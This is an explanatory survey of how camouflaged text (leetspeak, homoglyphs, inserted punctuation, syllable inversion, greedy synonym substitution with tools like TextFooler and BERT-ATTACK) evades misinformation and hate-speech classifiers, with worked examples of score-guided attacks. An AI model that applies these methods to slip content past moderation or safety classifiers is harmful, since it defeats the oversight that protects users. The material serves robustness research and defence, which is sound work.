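# Camouflage techniques for evading text classifiers: how they work and which ones transfer across datasets

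## What is camouflaged text, and why does it confuse a classifier?

Camouflaged text is text that its author has deliberately altered so that people can still read the message but an automatic filter is less likely to flag it. Someone who expects a platform to limit posts about vaccines might write "v4cc1ne". Most readers will quickly recognize the word, but a filter that has learned a lot about "vaccine" may have learned almost nothing about "v4cc1ne". This is character-level camouflage, which alters letters, symbols or spacing inside words. Word-level camouflage replaces, adds or rephrases whole words, for example by using "jab" for "vaccine", and the result can look like normal writing.

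Computer scientists treat camouflaged text as a kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. The model under attack is called the victim model. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, trace the idea to image recognition, where changes too small for people to notice misled accurate classifiers. Text is harder to alter discreetly, because a word such as "vaccine" can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's color can.

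Research on attacking text classifiers took off around 2017, but its results are hard to compare. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) reviewed earlier experiments on misinformation and found that virtually every one used a different dataset, classifier and attack, so success in one gives little reason to expect success in another.

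### From text to score

A text classifier assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "offensive" and "not offensive". Most recent classifiers are built on language models, which generally need a separate component, the tokenizer, to cut the text into tokens first. Tokens are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model uses each token's ID number to look up a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted to capture how the token behaves in text. If "dogs" is a single token, one vector has to cover both the animal and the plural. If the tokenizer splits the word into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog".

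The model then combines the vectors, layer by layer, so that each depends on its neighbours. *Camouflage is all you need* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato et al., 2024) compares three arrangements of these layers. Encoder-only models such as BERT turn a whole text into a numerical representation, which suits classification. Decoder-only models such as GPT continue a text from the words so far, though developers can also train them to output a class. Encoder-decoder models encode an input and generate a new sequence from it, as in machine translation.

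In a typical classifier, a small final layer turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. Przybyła and colleagues label a text x "non-credible" exactly when its score s(x) exceeds a threshold t, which is usually 0.5. Operators decide what happens when a score is high. In its *Moderation* documentation, OpenAI suggests filtering the content, sending it for review or intervening with the account. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents a setting that asks users to confirm that they want to publish a post when its toxicity score exceeds a chosen limit. Those scores come from Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer that closes on 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

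Because the classifier's decision depends on a threshold, camouflage only has to push the score below it. If the threshold is 0.5, a post that scores 0.55 may need only one changed word.

### How a familiar word falls to pieces

Tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a large sample of text, mainly by frequency, so common words get their own token while rarer ones are split into pieces. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the method BERT uses, WordPiece, as longest match first. The tokenizer takes the longest beginning of the word that is in the vocabulary, cuts it off, and repeats with what remains. Two hash signs mark a piece that does not start a word, so "johanson" may become "johan" and "##son".

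Suppose a toy vocabulary contains "vaccine", "v", "##4", "##cc", "##1" and "##ne". For "vaccine" the longest match is the whole word, and the tokenizer finishes in one step. For "v4cc1ne" it tries the full string, then "v4cc1n", then "v4cc1" and so on, and finds no match until only "v" is left. From the remaining "4cc1ne" it can take only "##4". Then come "##cc", "##1" and "##ne":

- vaccine → vaccine
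- v4cc1ne → v, ##4, ##cc, ##1, ##ne

BERT's actual vocabulary may split the string at different points, but the effect is similar. Five fragments that could come from a product code replace one token that appeared often in training sentences about medicine, and the fragments' vectors contain little information about vaccines.

Some pieces are less useful to a model than others. *LiteToken* (2026) shows how one extra letter can produce a bad split. "Assembly" is a single token, but "asssembly" can split into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is so rare that a model has had little chance to learn anything about it. The number of pieces matters as well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports tests in which researchers left the characters of a text alone but forced the tokenizer to split it into smaller and smaller pieces. Performance generally fell as the pieces got smaller, although language models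 coped with many unusual splits. Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits or symbols, is harder for a model to handle because it changes the characters too.

WordPiece splits text at spaces and punctuation before it looks for matches in its vocabulary, so "v-a-c-c-i-n-e" becomes seven separate letters and six hyphens. A homoglyph is a character from another alphabet that looks the same as the original letter but has a different computer code, such as the Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin "a". If the vocabulary lacks a character, WordPiece replaces the entire word with one "unknown" token. Dilworth (2026), in *Hijacking Text Heritage*, cites an experiment by Creo and colleagues on detectors of AI-generated text, where altering 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time.

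Altıntaş and colleagues tested how much the tokenizer matters by training fourteen language models that differed only in their tokenizers and giving them easy multiple-choice questions in clean and altered form. Relative to their accuracy on the clean questions, the models lost an average of 15% in English and 21% in four other languages when the text contained typos, homoglyphs, scanning errors or irregular spacing. They lost 53% with decorative Unicode characters, such as letters inside circles. One model lost only 11% with these characters because its tokenizer first converts them to plain ones, a form of normalisation. Increasing model size hardly helped. The average loss across all kinds of alteration was 26% with 300 million parameters, 26% with 1 billion and 22% with 7 billion.

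Broken tokens are only part of the explanation, though. One of the fourteen models reads single bytes, so it has no word tokens to break, yet it lost 14% on the English typos and homoglyphs, about the same as the rest. An altered spelling is still unfamiliar when it is read as bytes. The tests put general-knowledge questions to fairly small models, so the percentages help explain the mechanism but do not predict how much a moderation filter would lose.

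A disguise can also become less effective as it becomes more common. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web text full of the typo "teh" is more likely to have a token for it. By the same logic, a disguise that is popular enough could get its own token, and a classifier could learn what it means.

### When every word stays ordinary

Swapping one word for another doesn't disrupt tokenization, but it can still change a classifier's decision. In a propaganda-detection test reported by Przybyła and colleagues, a classifier labelled a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 94.76% certainty. An attack program tried 26 rewordings, and the one that worked replaced "Despite" with "Given". The classifier then labelled the sentence free of propaganda with 54.65% certainty, which means the propaganda score fell from about 0.95 to about 0.45.

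The case is odd because the loaded phrase is still there. A person looking for propaganda would surely point to "hysteria" sooner than "despite". But a classifier learns any features that separate the classes in its training examples, including some that have little to do with why anyone would object to the text. For instance, the classifiers that Przybyła and colleagues trained to spot one-sided news cannot check facts against an outside source, so they rely on stylistic cues alone.

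Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* that BERT and related models give weight to more of the words in a text, while other networks often concentrate on certain keywords. Changing a few words is more likely to overturn a classifier's decision when it relies on keywords.

This difference in mechanism suggests that character-level camouflage should transfer better across datasets than the other kind. A given tokenizer splits "v4cc1ne" the same way wherever the word appears, whereas whether a classifier treats "despite" as a sign of propaganda depends on its training examples. Even so, character-level camouflage is useful only if it disguises a word that the classifier relied on.

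### What the attacker knows

The attack program in the propaganda example could see the classifier's score after each attempt. This access is a considerable advantage, and experiments differ in how much of it the attacker has.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its internal numbers, and can calculate which parts of a text affect the score most. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output. Przybyła and colleagues consider neither realistic for a social network. Platforms rarely publish their filters and probably update them often, but so many developers build on the same few well-known models that an outsider can guess a good deal about a filter. They therefore use a grey-box setting, in which the attacker gets the label and the score, a general description of the model's design, and the training data, but not the internal numbers.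 With the score, an attacker can see that a rewording has lowered it from 0.95 to 0.70 and continue in that direction, even if the label is still "flagged". They allow unlimited attempts in their tests but record the number, since a real service might block someone who submits the same post hundreds of times.

People who post by hand have no such tools, and they may not need them. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, asked three people to mark the three words in each of 100 hateful posts that a poster would most likely disguise. They compiled the answers into a dictionary and used it to disguise one word per post in four datasets. This reduced detection almost as much as choosing the word with a list derived from the internals of a trained classifier. Disguising a random word had little effect, so people evidently have a fair idea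 of which words get a post flagged.

### Counting the damage

Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is a poor measure for moderation because offensive posts are usually a minority. In one of Aggarwal and Zesch's datasets, only 6% of posts were hateful, so a filter that flagged nothing would be 94% accurate. Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts a small class as much as a large one. F1 is calculated from precision, the share of posts assigned to a class that belong there, and recall, the share of posts belonging to the class that the classifier finds. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so a low value in either gives a low F1. The filter that flags nothing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.48.

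In an invented test set of 100 posts, 20 are offensive and 80 are harmless. A classifier catches 16 of the offensive posts and wrongly flags 4 harmless ones. Someone then camouflages all 20 offensive posts, and the classifier misses 8 of the 16 it caught before.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 4 of 80 | 4 of 80 |
| F1, offensive class | 0.80 | 0.50 |
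| F1, harmless class | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 84% |

The filter now misses 12 offensive posts, up from 4, but accuracy has dropped by only eight points. Macro-F1 has dropped by about 0.17, or 20% of its starting value. Both the absolute and relative drops are valid ways to state the loss, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge the attack.

The confusion rate is the share of attacked texts for which the classifier's decision changes. Here it is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Przybyła and colleagues define a targeted attack as one that attacks only the texts the classifier originally caught. Here that would mean attacking 16 posts, and the same eight successes would give a rate of 50%.

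Neither score measures whether people can still read the result, so Przybyła and colleagues also multiply each success by two similarity scores, one for meaning and one for characters. The character score is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer text. Changing "vaccine" to "v4cc1ne" gives a score of 1 − 2/7, or about 0.71, when the word is compared alone. In a 70-character sentence, the same two edits give a score of about 0.97.

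### Four meanings of "transfer"

Researchers say that an attack "transfers" when they have shown any of several quite different things.

A camouflage technique transfers across datasets if it lowers detection on one dataset and also on another. Experimenters apply the technique afresh to the new texts, normally against a classifier trained on the new dataset, so only the technique itself carries over. This is straightforward for a fixed rule such as "replace vowels with digits". An attack that searches for the best substitute words runs a new search for each text, so success on both datasets shows that the search works in general but leaves open whether any particular substitution does.

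In model transfer, someone alters a text until it gets past one classifier, then gives it unchanged to a different one. Yuan and colleagues tested this across 63 models and found that how a model tokenizes text affected the outcome more than its architecture, word vectors or depth.

A fixed replacement rule can also work on texts other than the one it came from. Yuan and colleagues derived such rules from successful attacks and applied them to other news items, changing "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" in one. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports a similar test with fixed triggers, which are wordings meant to work on any text. Triggers made against a classifier for one sentiment dataset lowered the accuracy of another classifier, trained on IMDB film reviews, by 18% to 34%. This test is stricter than dataset transfer because the attacker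 doesn't adapt the attack to the new data.

Adversarial training, or training a classifier on text that includes camouflaged examples, may teach it to recognize only the techniques used in those examples. Huertas-García and colleagues therefore tested their adversarially trained models on text altered with AugLy, a separate software library whose alterations were not in the training data.

### Where the practice came from

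Leetspeak is older than the classifiers it now confuses. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) gives two uncertain accounts of its origin. In one, early internet hackers replaced letters with other characters to hide their material from keyword searches. In the other, users of bulletin board systems, the forerunners of today's forums, did it to get around censorship. The name probably comes from "elite", after the few who could read it. Online gamers later adopted the style for fun.

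According to Przybyła and colleagues, research on classifiers that face a deliberate opponent began with a 2004 paper by Dalvi and others on detecting email spam, years before neural networks dominated the field.

The COVID-19 pandemic then gave many ordinary users a reason to disguise words. In November 2021, *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation* (Steinberg, 2021) reported that users were misspelling words and inserting symbols to avoid the platforms' rules on pandemic misinformation. Some of these posts escaped moderation and others did not. A month later, Romero-Vicente (2021) of EU DisinfoLab published a case study of disguised Spanish keywords on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. For "vacuna" (vaccine) she found "V4CUN4", "V.A.C.U.N.A" and "NACUVA" (the syllables rearranged). Some users replaced "Covid-19" with "Bicho 19" (roughly "bug 19"). One Facebook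 post with a disguised keyword had 84,000 views, and a tweet in EU DisinfoLab's *Annex 1. Other examples of Covid-19 camouflaged words on social media* (2021) had 1.9 million.

Romero-Vicente deliberately collected striking cases, so her figures do not measure how often camouflage was the reason a post stayed up. Facebook attached a general notice about vaccine safety to one post full of altered words, and she could not tell whether the system had recognised those words or reacted to something else. Huertas-García and colleagues modelled pyleetspeak, a public program that camouflages any text automatically, on her list of techniques.

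## How are the letters of a word disguised?

Character-level camouflage can replace a word's letters, insert characters between them, remove the spaces around the word or change the order of its letters. The table below applies each technique to "vaccine". The token splits assume a toy WordPiece vocabulary that contains "vaccine", "the", "vac", "cine" and some shorter pieces, but no Cyrillic letters.

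| Technique | Result | Tokens | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | vaccine | vaccine | Nothing |
| Leetspeak | v4cc1ne | v, ##4, ##cc, ##1, ##ne | Read digits as the letters they resemble |
| Homoglyph | vаccine (with a Cyrillic "а") | unknown | Nothing |
| Punctuation | v.a.c.c.i.n.e | seven letters, six full stops | Skip the marks |
| Added space | vac cine | vac, cine | Join the halves |
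| Removed space | thevaccine | the, ##vac, ##cine | Find where the words begin |
| Typing error | vacicne | vac, ##i, ##c, ##ne | Correct the spelling |
| Syllable inversion | cinevac | cine, ##vac | Put the syllables back in order |

The number of tokens doesn't reliably show how badly a word has been damaged. Thirteen tokens still more or less spell out the word, while the single "unknown" token contains no information about it.

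### Replacing letters

Leetspeak ranges from swapping vowels for digits to building one letter out of several marks, such as "\\/" for "v". The elaborate versions split a word into more tokens, because WordPiece makes every punctuation mark a separate token. They are also harder to read. Readers can guess a word from its shape when two letters have changed, but may have to puzzle it out when all of them have.

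Leetspeak is difficult to block with a list of banned words because each word can be spelled in so many ways. If each of the three vowels in "vaccine" can stay as it is or be replaced by one of two symbols, the word has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 spellings, and 26 of them are disguised.

A homoglyph, such as a Cyrillic "а" in place of a Latin "a", leaves the word looking the same, so people can read it with no extra effort. If the tokenizer's vocabulary includes the Cyrillic letter, the tokenizer splits the word into pieces around it. Otherwise, it replaces the whole word with an unknown token.

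Accented letters disguise a word much as homoglyphs do, but the change is visible, and whether it works can depend on a single preprocessing step. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, attacked two classifiers with VIPER, a program that swaps plain letters for accented ones. One classifier used BERT and the other used RoBERTa, a close relative with a different tokenizer. On three datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying, VIPER overturned 99% to 100% of RoBERTa's correct decisions but only 1% to 13% of BERT's. The version of BERT they used strips accents first, which turns "vàccine" back into "vaccine", while RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them. The disguise therefore transferred almost perfectly across the datasets but hardly at all between the two models.

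The gap between the two models was smaller with ordinary homoglyphs, which overturned 50% to 68% of BERT's decisions and 38% to 52% of RoBERTa's. Capital letters can also matter. The version of BERT in these tests ignores case, so it treats "VacCINE" and "vaccine" as the same word, while RoBERTa treats them as different words.

### Separating and joining

Added punctuation and spaces leave every letter in place, so their effect depends on where they break the word. "Vac-cine" gives the tokens "vac", "-" and "cine", and a model may have learned something useful about "vac" from other texts. A mark after every letter leaves only single letters, which appear in thousands of unrelated words. People can read either version well as long as the pattern is regular.

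A zero-width space is a character that takes up no room on the screen. A word with one in the middle looks unchanged, but a tokenizer that doesn't remove the character receives a different string.

Removing spaces disguises a word without changing its letters, because the tokenizer splits the word differently. In "thevaccine", the tokenizer takes "the" and then needs a piece marked as continuing a word. The token "vaccine" isn't marked that way, so the tokenizer uses "##vac" and "##cine" instead. A model that splits text only at spaces fares worse, because it treats an entire sentence without spaces as one word that did not appear in its training data.

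Kahu and Ahuja (2025) suggest this explanation for their own results in *All You Need is "Leet"*. They tested two hate-speech detectors and found that removing spaces or replacing them with underscores lowered detection more than look-alike letters did, and that typing errors lowered it least. But the comparison favours the changes to spaces, because they affected every gap in a post, while typing errors affected at most two words. The experiments also seem to be older than their publication date, since the references stop at 2019. One of the detectors was a simple statistical model.

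The same label can also mean different things in different papers. Kahu and Ahuja's "leet speak" consists mostly of replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic and other look-alikes, which most other researchers would call homoglyphs.

### Misspelling and reordering

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, use four kinds of typing error, which they illustrate with "computer":

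- swapping two neighbouring letters (comptuer)
- substituting a random letter (computnr)
- deleting a letter (compter)
- inserting a letter (comnputer)

Gao and colleagues point to psychological research showing that people can read sentences with a few such errors. However, an error can produce a different real word. One extra letter turns "vaccine" into "vaccines", and one missing letter turns "garbage" into "garage", which changes the message. Gao and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. But this comparison treats misspellings as random strings, when they are close to a real word, and real words tend to have other real words close to them in spelling.

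Syllable inversion leaves larger pieces of a word intact than the other techniques do. When "vaccine" becomes "cinevac", both halves survive as tokens, but "cine" is associated more with films than with medicine. Readers have to notice that the syllables are out of order and rearrange them, which is easier if they have seen the trick before or can guess the word from the rest of the sentence. Huertas-García and colleagues describe inversion as less common than leetspeak and punctuation.

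### How pyleetspeak builds a disguised text

Researchers need a program to generate thousands of camouflaged texts to test a classifier on. Huertas-García and colleagues modelled one such program, pyleetspeak, on documented cases from social media. It works in three stages.

It first chooses which words to disguise. People who camouflage a post usually alter its most important words and leave the rest alone, so pyleetspeak uses KeyBERT, a program that extracts keywords. KeyBERT converts the whole text into one vector, **d**, and each word into another, **w**, and then calculates their cosine similarity:

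cos(**w**, **d**) = (**w** · **d**) / (|**w**| |**d**|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The words with the highest values are the closest in meaning to the whole text, and they become the keywords. In "The new vaccine will reach every pharmacy by Monday", "vaccine" and "pharmacy" should score well above "every" and "by". Huertas-García and colleagues set a limit of five keywords per text for their published dataset. Users can also add words that the program must always disguise.

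Next, the program draws a technique at random. In 10% of cases it inverts syllables. In the remaining 90% it applies leetspeak with a probability of 45%, punctuation with 25% and both together with 30%. Multiplying by 0.9 gives the shares of the total:

| Technique | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 40.5% |
| Leetspeak and punctuation | 27% |
| Punctuation | 22.5% |
| Syllable inversion | 10% |

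Inversion always occurs alone in the mixture because the researchers found no evidence that people combine it with other techniques. The other shares are their informed guess at what best reflects reality, since they did not count how often each technique occurs on social media.

In the final stage, a set of parameters controls how heavy the disguise is. For leetspeak, one parameter is the probability that the program changes a given letter of the alphabet (0.8 in the published dataset), and another is the share of that letter's occurrences that it then changes (0.5). "Vaccination" contains two a's, so there was an 80% chance that the program would replace one of them and a 20% chance that it would replace neither.

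A third parameter controls consistency. If "a" can become "4" or "@", a consistent disguise gives "v4ccin4tion" and an inconsistent one may give "v@ccin4tion". Huertas-García and colleagues note that real users tend to stick to one symbol per letter, and they set the probability of consistency at 60%. They drew the symbols from a basic set 50% of the time, an intermediate set 40% and an advanced set 10%.

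Punctuation has similar controls. The program can put the marks between syllables or between any two letters. A separate setting puts one after every letter, the pattern Romero-Vicente found most often in her Spanish examples. For inversion, the program splits the word into syllables and swaps two at random, with a limit on how far apart they can be. A two-syllable word like "vaccine" has one possible swap, and a four-syllable word like "vaccination" has six.

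The source texts were news commentary, web pages, TED talks and Wikipedia articles in five languages. The researchers used the results to train a model that spots camouflaged words. For their later paper, *Camouflage is all you need*, Huertas-García and colleagues grouped the settings into three levels of difficulty.

pyleetspeak never consults the classifier that its texts are meant to fool. This makes it convenient for comparing datasets, since the same settings can produce test material from any collection of texts. It also means that the program may disguise the wrong words. KeyBERT looks for the words that best represent the topic, and a classifier may be relying on something else entirely, like the "despite" that gave away a supposed piece of propaganda.

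### Choosing words at random

AugLy, the library that Huertas-García and colleagues used as an outside check on their results, alters text without looking for important words. In *AugLy*, Papakipos and Bitton (2022) of Meta AI present it as a tool for testing how well models withstand the alterations that people make online. It has more than 100 types of alteration for images, audio, video and text. Those for text include typing errors, similar-looking characters, extra punctuation, zero-width characters, split words and changes of font. The paper compares the functions' speed with that of rival libraries, but it tests their effect on models only for images.

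*Camouflage is all you need* illustrates random word choice with a news item about the head of the US Food and Drug Administration and a COVID-19 treatment. At its easiest level, pyleetspeak altered "FDA", "chief", "patients" and "agency". AugLy altered "comments", "COVID-19" and "stirred", but also "for" and "at". Disguising "for" is unlikely to change how a classifier labels a sentence, and Aggarwal and Zesch found that disguising a random word in a hateful post had little effect. AugLy should therefore usually do less harm than a generator that picks keywords, if both alter the same number of words.

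Huertas-García and colleagues nevertheless had a good reason to include AugLy, because a model trained on pyleetspeak's output might learn patterns specific to that program, such as the symbols it uses most or its tendency to choose topical words. AugLy disguises words differently, so its output can show whether the model has learned anything more general. AugLy can't invert syllables, though, so it provides no check on that technique.

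### Choosing words by their effect on the score

Unlike pyleetspeak and AugLy, DeepWordBug (Gao et al., 2018) queries the victim model. It submits altered versions of a text, uses the model's scores to work out which words matter most, and misspells those words. It doesn't need access to the model's internal values.

The simplest of its ranking methods replaces one word at a time with the "unknown" token and records how far the score falls. If F is the victim's score for the class it has chosen, the importance of word i is

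importance(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

Suppose a misinformation filter gives "This miracle vaccine cures everything overnight" a score of 0.92. The numbers here are invented:

| Word replaced | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| This | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| miracle | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| vaccine | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| cures | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| everything | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| overnight | 0.77 | 0.15 |

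DeepWordBug would edit "miracle" and "cures" first. Limited to two edits by substitution, it might produce "This mirazle vaccine cuxes everything overnight". A generator that targets topic words would probably have started with "vaccine", which ranks fourth here.

Gao and colleagues also designed ranking methods for neural networks that process a sentence one word at a time. The first subtracts the network's score just before a word from its score just after it. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", it subtracts the score for "This is definitely my" from the score for "This is definitely my favorite". The second works from the other end of the sentence, subtracting the score for "restaurant" from the score for "favorite restaurant". The third adds the two results, with an adjustable weight on the second.

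After the ranking, the program works down the list and edits words until it reaches its limit. It doesn't recheck the score between edits, so it may go on altering a text that would already have evaded the classifier. The limit in the main experiments was 30 character edits. The news items in one of the datasets averaged about 41 words, so 30 edits at one per word would misspell almost three-quarters of the words in an average item.

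The type of misspelling made little difference to the word-based network. Its dictionary contained whole words, so "vacicne", "vaccime" and "vacine" would all have become the same "unknown" token. Which words were misspelled mattered much more. On average, the network lost 7% of its accuracy when random words were misspelled and 68% when the words were chosen with the best ranking method. For a model like BERT, the type of error probably matters more, because one misspelling may leave a telling piece such as "vac" intact and another may destroy it.

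### Do people write like this?

The programs described so far follow rules that researchers wrote. Le and colleagues found that people use a wider range of disguises. People hyphenate words ("de-pres-sion"), stretch them ("diiirty"), spell them by sound ("republikan"), and capitalize part of a word to bring out a second meaning ("democRATs"). Some of these disguises depend on a pun or on the context, so they are difficult to turn into rules.

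To measure the gap, the researchers used attack programs to disguise offensive words, then searched for those spellings in real comments. For Reddit, they used five very common words and counted a spelling only if at least 50 different people had written it. For news sites, they used more than 3,000 words and searched 34 million comments.

| Program | Spellings found on Reddit | Spellings found in news comments |
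|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

TextBugger imitates human typing errors, yet more than nine in ten of its spellings never appeared in the news comments. The figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug on Reddit are based on only 31 spellings each. The DeepWordBug row is also weak evidence about the program Gao and colleagues described, because the version in this comparison used homoglyphs instead of typing errors. pyleetspeak came later and is not in the comparison. Its rules follow documented cases, so it might do better than VIPER, but its random combinations of symbols would surely include many that nobody has ever typed.

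ANTHRO is the researchers' own program, and its lead is partly built in because it collects spellings from people's writing instead of inventing them. It has gathered more than 600,000 from 18 million sentences, including Reddit and news comments. To match spellings to words, it adapts Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar-sounding consonants sharing a digit. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530, and "vaccine" and "vakcine" both become V250. The adapted version also treats look-alike symbols as letters, so it can match "v@ccine", and it can keep more than the first letter to avoid false matches. A limit on the number of character edits then removes words that share a code by coincidence.

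ANTHRO attacks a classifier by ranking the words much as other attack programs do, then trying the human spellings it has for each one and keeping the spelling that lowers the score most. It stops as soon as the label changes. Spellings that people really use were about as effective as invented ones. On the three datasets, ANTHRO overturned 71% to 82% of BERT's correct decisions and 78% to 93% of RoBERTa's, while TextBugger, which invents its spellings, overturned 76% to 94% of BERT's and 72% to 87% of RoBERTa's.

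Le and colleagues also showed pairs of attacked texts to crowd workers and professional annotators, who more often thought a person had written ANTHRO's version. They found "ign0rant" natural but not "ignorajt". Some annotators said they based their judgments on what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube.

Two of the same researchers later turned these spellings into a public test set. Ye, Le and Lee (2025), in *NoisyHate*, argue that machine-generated disguises lack some traits of human ones, and that detectors need testing on disguises people have written. The first version, *NoisyHate* (2023), started from comments released by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. The researchers used BERT to pick the word to alter in each sentence, replaced it with a human-written spelling from ANTHRO, and had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk check the result. They then dropped the low-quality samples.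 The human spellings still got toxic sentences past BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective.

*NoisyHate* is human-written in the sense that people invented the spellings and approved the finished sentences, but a model chose which word to disguise. It is therefore good evidence of how detectors handle realistic spellings, but weaker evidence of how they handle realistic posts, in which the writer also chooses the word, may disguise several, and may add an emoji or a coded phrase.

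The earlier experiments by Le and colleagues help separate the effect of the spelling from the effect of the search. They replaced randomly chosen words in 200 toxic comments with misspellings written by people. Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they altered a quarter of the words, and to 0.82 when they altered half. (All the comments were toxic, so "precision" here presumably means the share that Perspective still flagged.) They then had a program search for the most damaging words and spellings, using misspellings generated by TextBugger as well as the human ones, and precision fell to 0.12. Realistic misspellings did fairly little harm when the words were chosen at random. Most of the damage came from testing one version after another, which ordinary users can do only by posting and seeing what stays up.

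## How are whole words replaced or added?

Like DeepWordBug, a word-level camouflage program tests one version of a text after another, but it replaces words with other real words instead of misspelling them. A spell-checker then finds nothing to correct, and the tokenizer handles every word normally. The hard part is finding a word that changes the classifier's decision without changing the message.

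### The usual procedure

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set out the procedure that most such programs follow. Their own version, TextFooler, works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the victim model's score falls. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the highest-ranked word and list up to 50 substitutes with similar meanings.
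3. Discard any substitute that is a different part of speech, or that moves the meaning of the whole sentence too far according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
4. Try each remaining substitute on the victim. If any of them changes the decision, keep the one that best preserves the meaning and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

This is a greedy search, because it settles each word before moving on and never goes back.

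In the invented example from the previous section, a misinformation filter gave "This miracle vaccine cures everything overnight" a score of 0.92, and "miracle" and "cures" were the most important words. If the threshold is 0.5, the search might continue as follows (these numbers are invented too):

| Word | Substitute | Filters | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| miracle | miraculously | Wrong part of speech | |
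| miracle | marvel | Passes | 0.78 |
| miracle | wonder | Passes | 0.70 |
| cures | pickles | Sentence meaning too different | |
| cures | heals | Passes | 0.56 |
| cures | treats | Passes | 0.47 |

The program's final output is "This wonder vaccine treats everything overnight". The filters rejected "pickles", which is a synonym for "cures" only when talking about food. They accepted "treats", although it is a weaker claim than "cures".

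As with misspellings, ranking the words matters a lot. On short film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. The sentence filter makes the attack slightly less successful but improves the wording. Without it, accuracy fell to 6.2%, but "expressive" faces became "diction" faces instead of "affective" ones.

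*TextAttack* (2020) presents a software library that builds attacks from a goal, a source of substitutes, constraints and a search method. The attacks below differ mainly in their substitutes and search methods.

### Where the substitutes come from

The simplest source of replacement words is a thesaurus. PWWS, a greedy program from 2019, takes synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. PWWS is one of eight attacks in BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues' framework for testing misinformation classifiers.

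TextFooler uses word vectors to find the words closest to the original. Ordinary vectors place words that appear in similar sentences close together, even opposites like "cheap" and "expensive", so TextFooler uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together. But each word still has only one vector, so a replacement can match the wrong sense of the word. Jin and colleagues report that "One man shows the ransom money" became "One man testify the ransom money".

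Genetic, a program from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), uses similar vectors but also uses a language model to rank the candidate words by how well they fit the surrounding text. The program then keeps the best four.

BERT can also suggest the substitutes itself, since it learned language by predicting hidden words. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses one copy of BERT to attack another trained as a classifier. It hides words only to rank them. It leaves the original word visible when generating substitutes, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT would be just as likely to predict "dog". One pass through BERT yields candidates for every position. Some candidates mean the opposite of the original word, so for reviews Li and colleagues filtered those out with synonym dictionaries. BAE, also built on BERT,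 can insert new words as well as replace old ones.

Przybyła and colleagues found that BERT-ATTACK generally did better than programs using WordNet or word vectors, probably because its suggestions take account of context. But context alone doesn't guarantee success. BAE also gets its words from BERT, yet it changed only 21% of decisions in the propaganda test, compared with 72% for BERT-ATTACK.

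### How "Despite" became "Given"

The propaganda example from the first section came from BERT-ATTACK. The sentence has 23 words. It begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and goes on to insist that the Trump administration was firm with Russia. The victim was a BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads a text in both directions. Przybyła and colleagues give the original sentence, the successful version and the number of tries. The steps in between follow from BERT-ATTACK's design:

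1. The network labels the original sentence propaganda with 94.76% certainty.
2. BERT-ATTACK hides each word in turn and records the change in the score. "Despite" comes out at or near the top of the ranking.
3. BERT suggests words that would fit in its place, and the program tries them one by one.
4. With "Given", the network labels the sentence free of propaganda with 54.65% certainty, and the program stops after 26 tries.

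If the 26 tries include one for each hidden word, only about three tested substitutes. Those were enough to move the odds from about 18 to 1 in favour of propaganda to slightly less than even.

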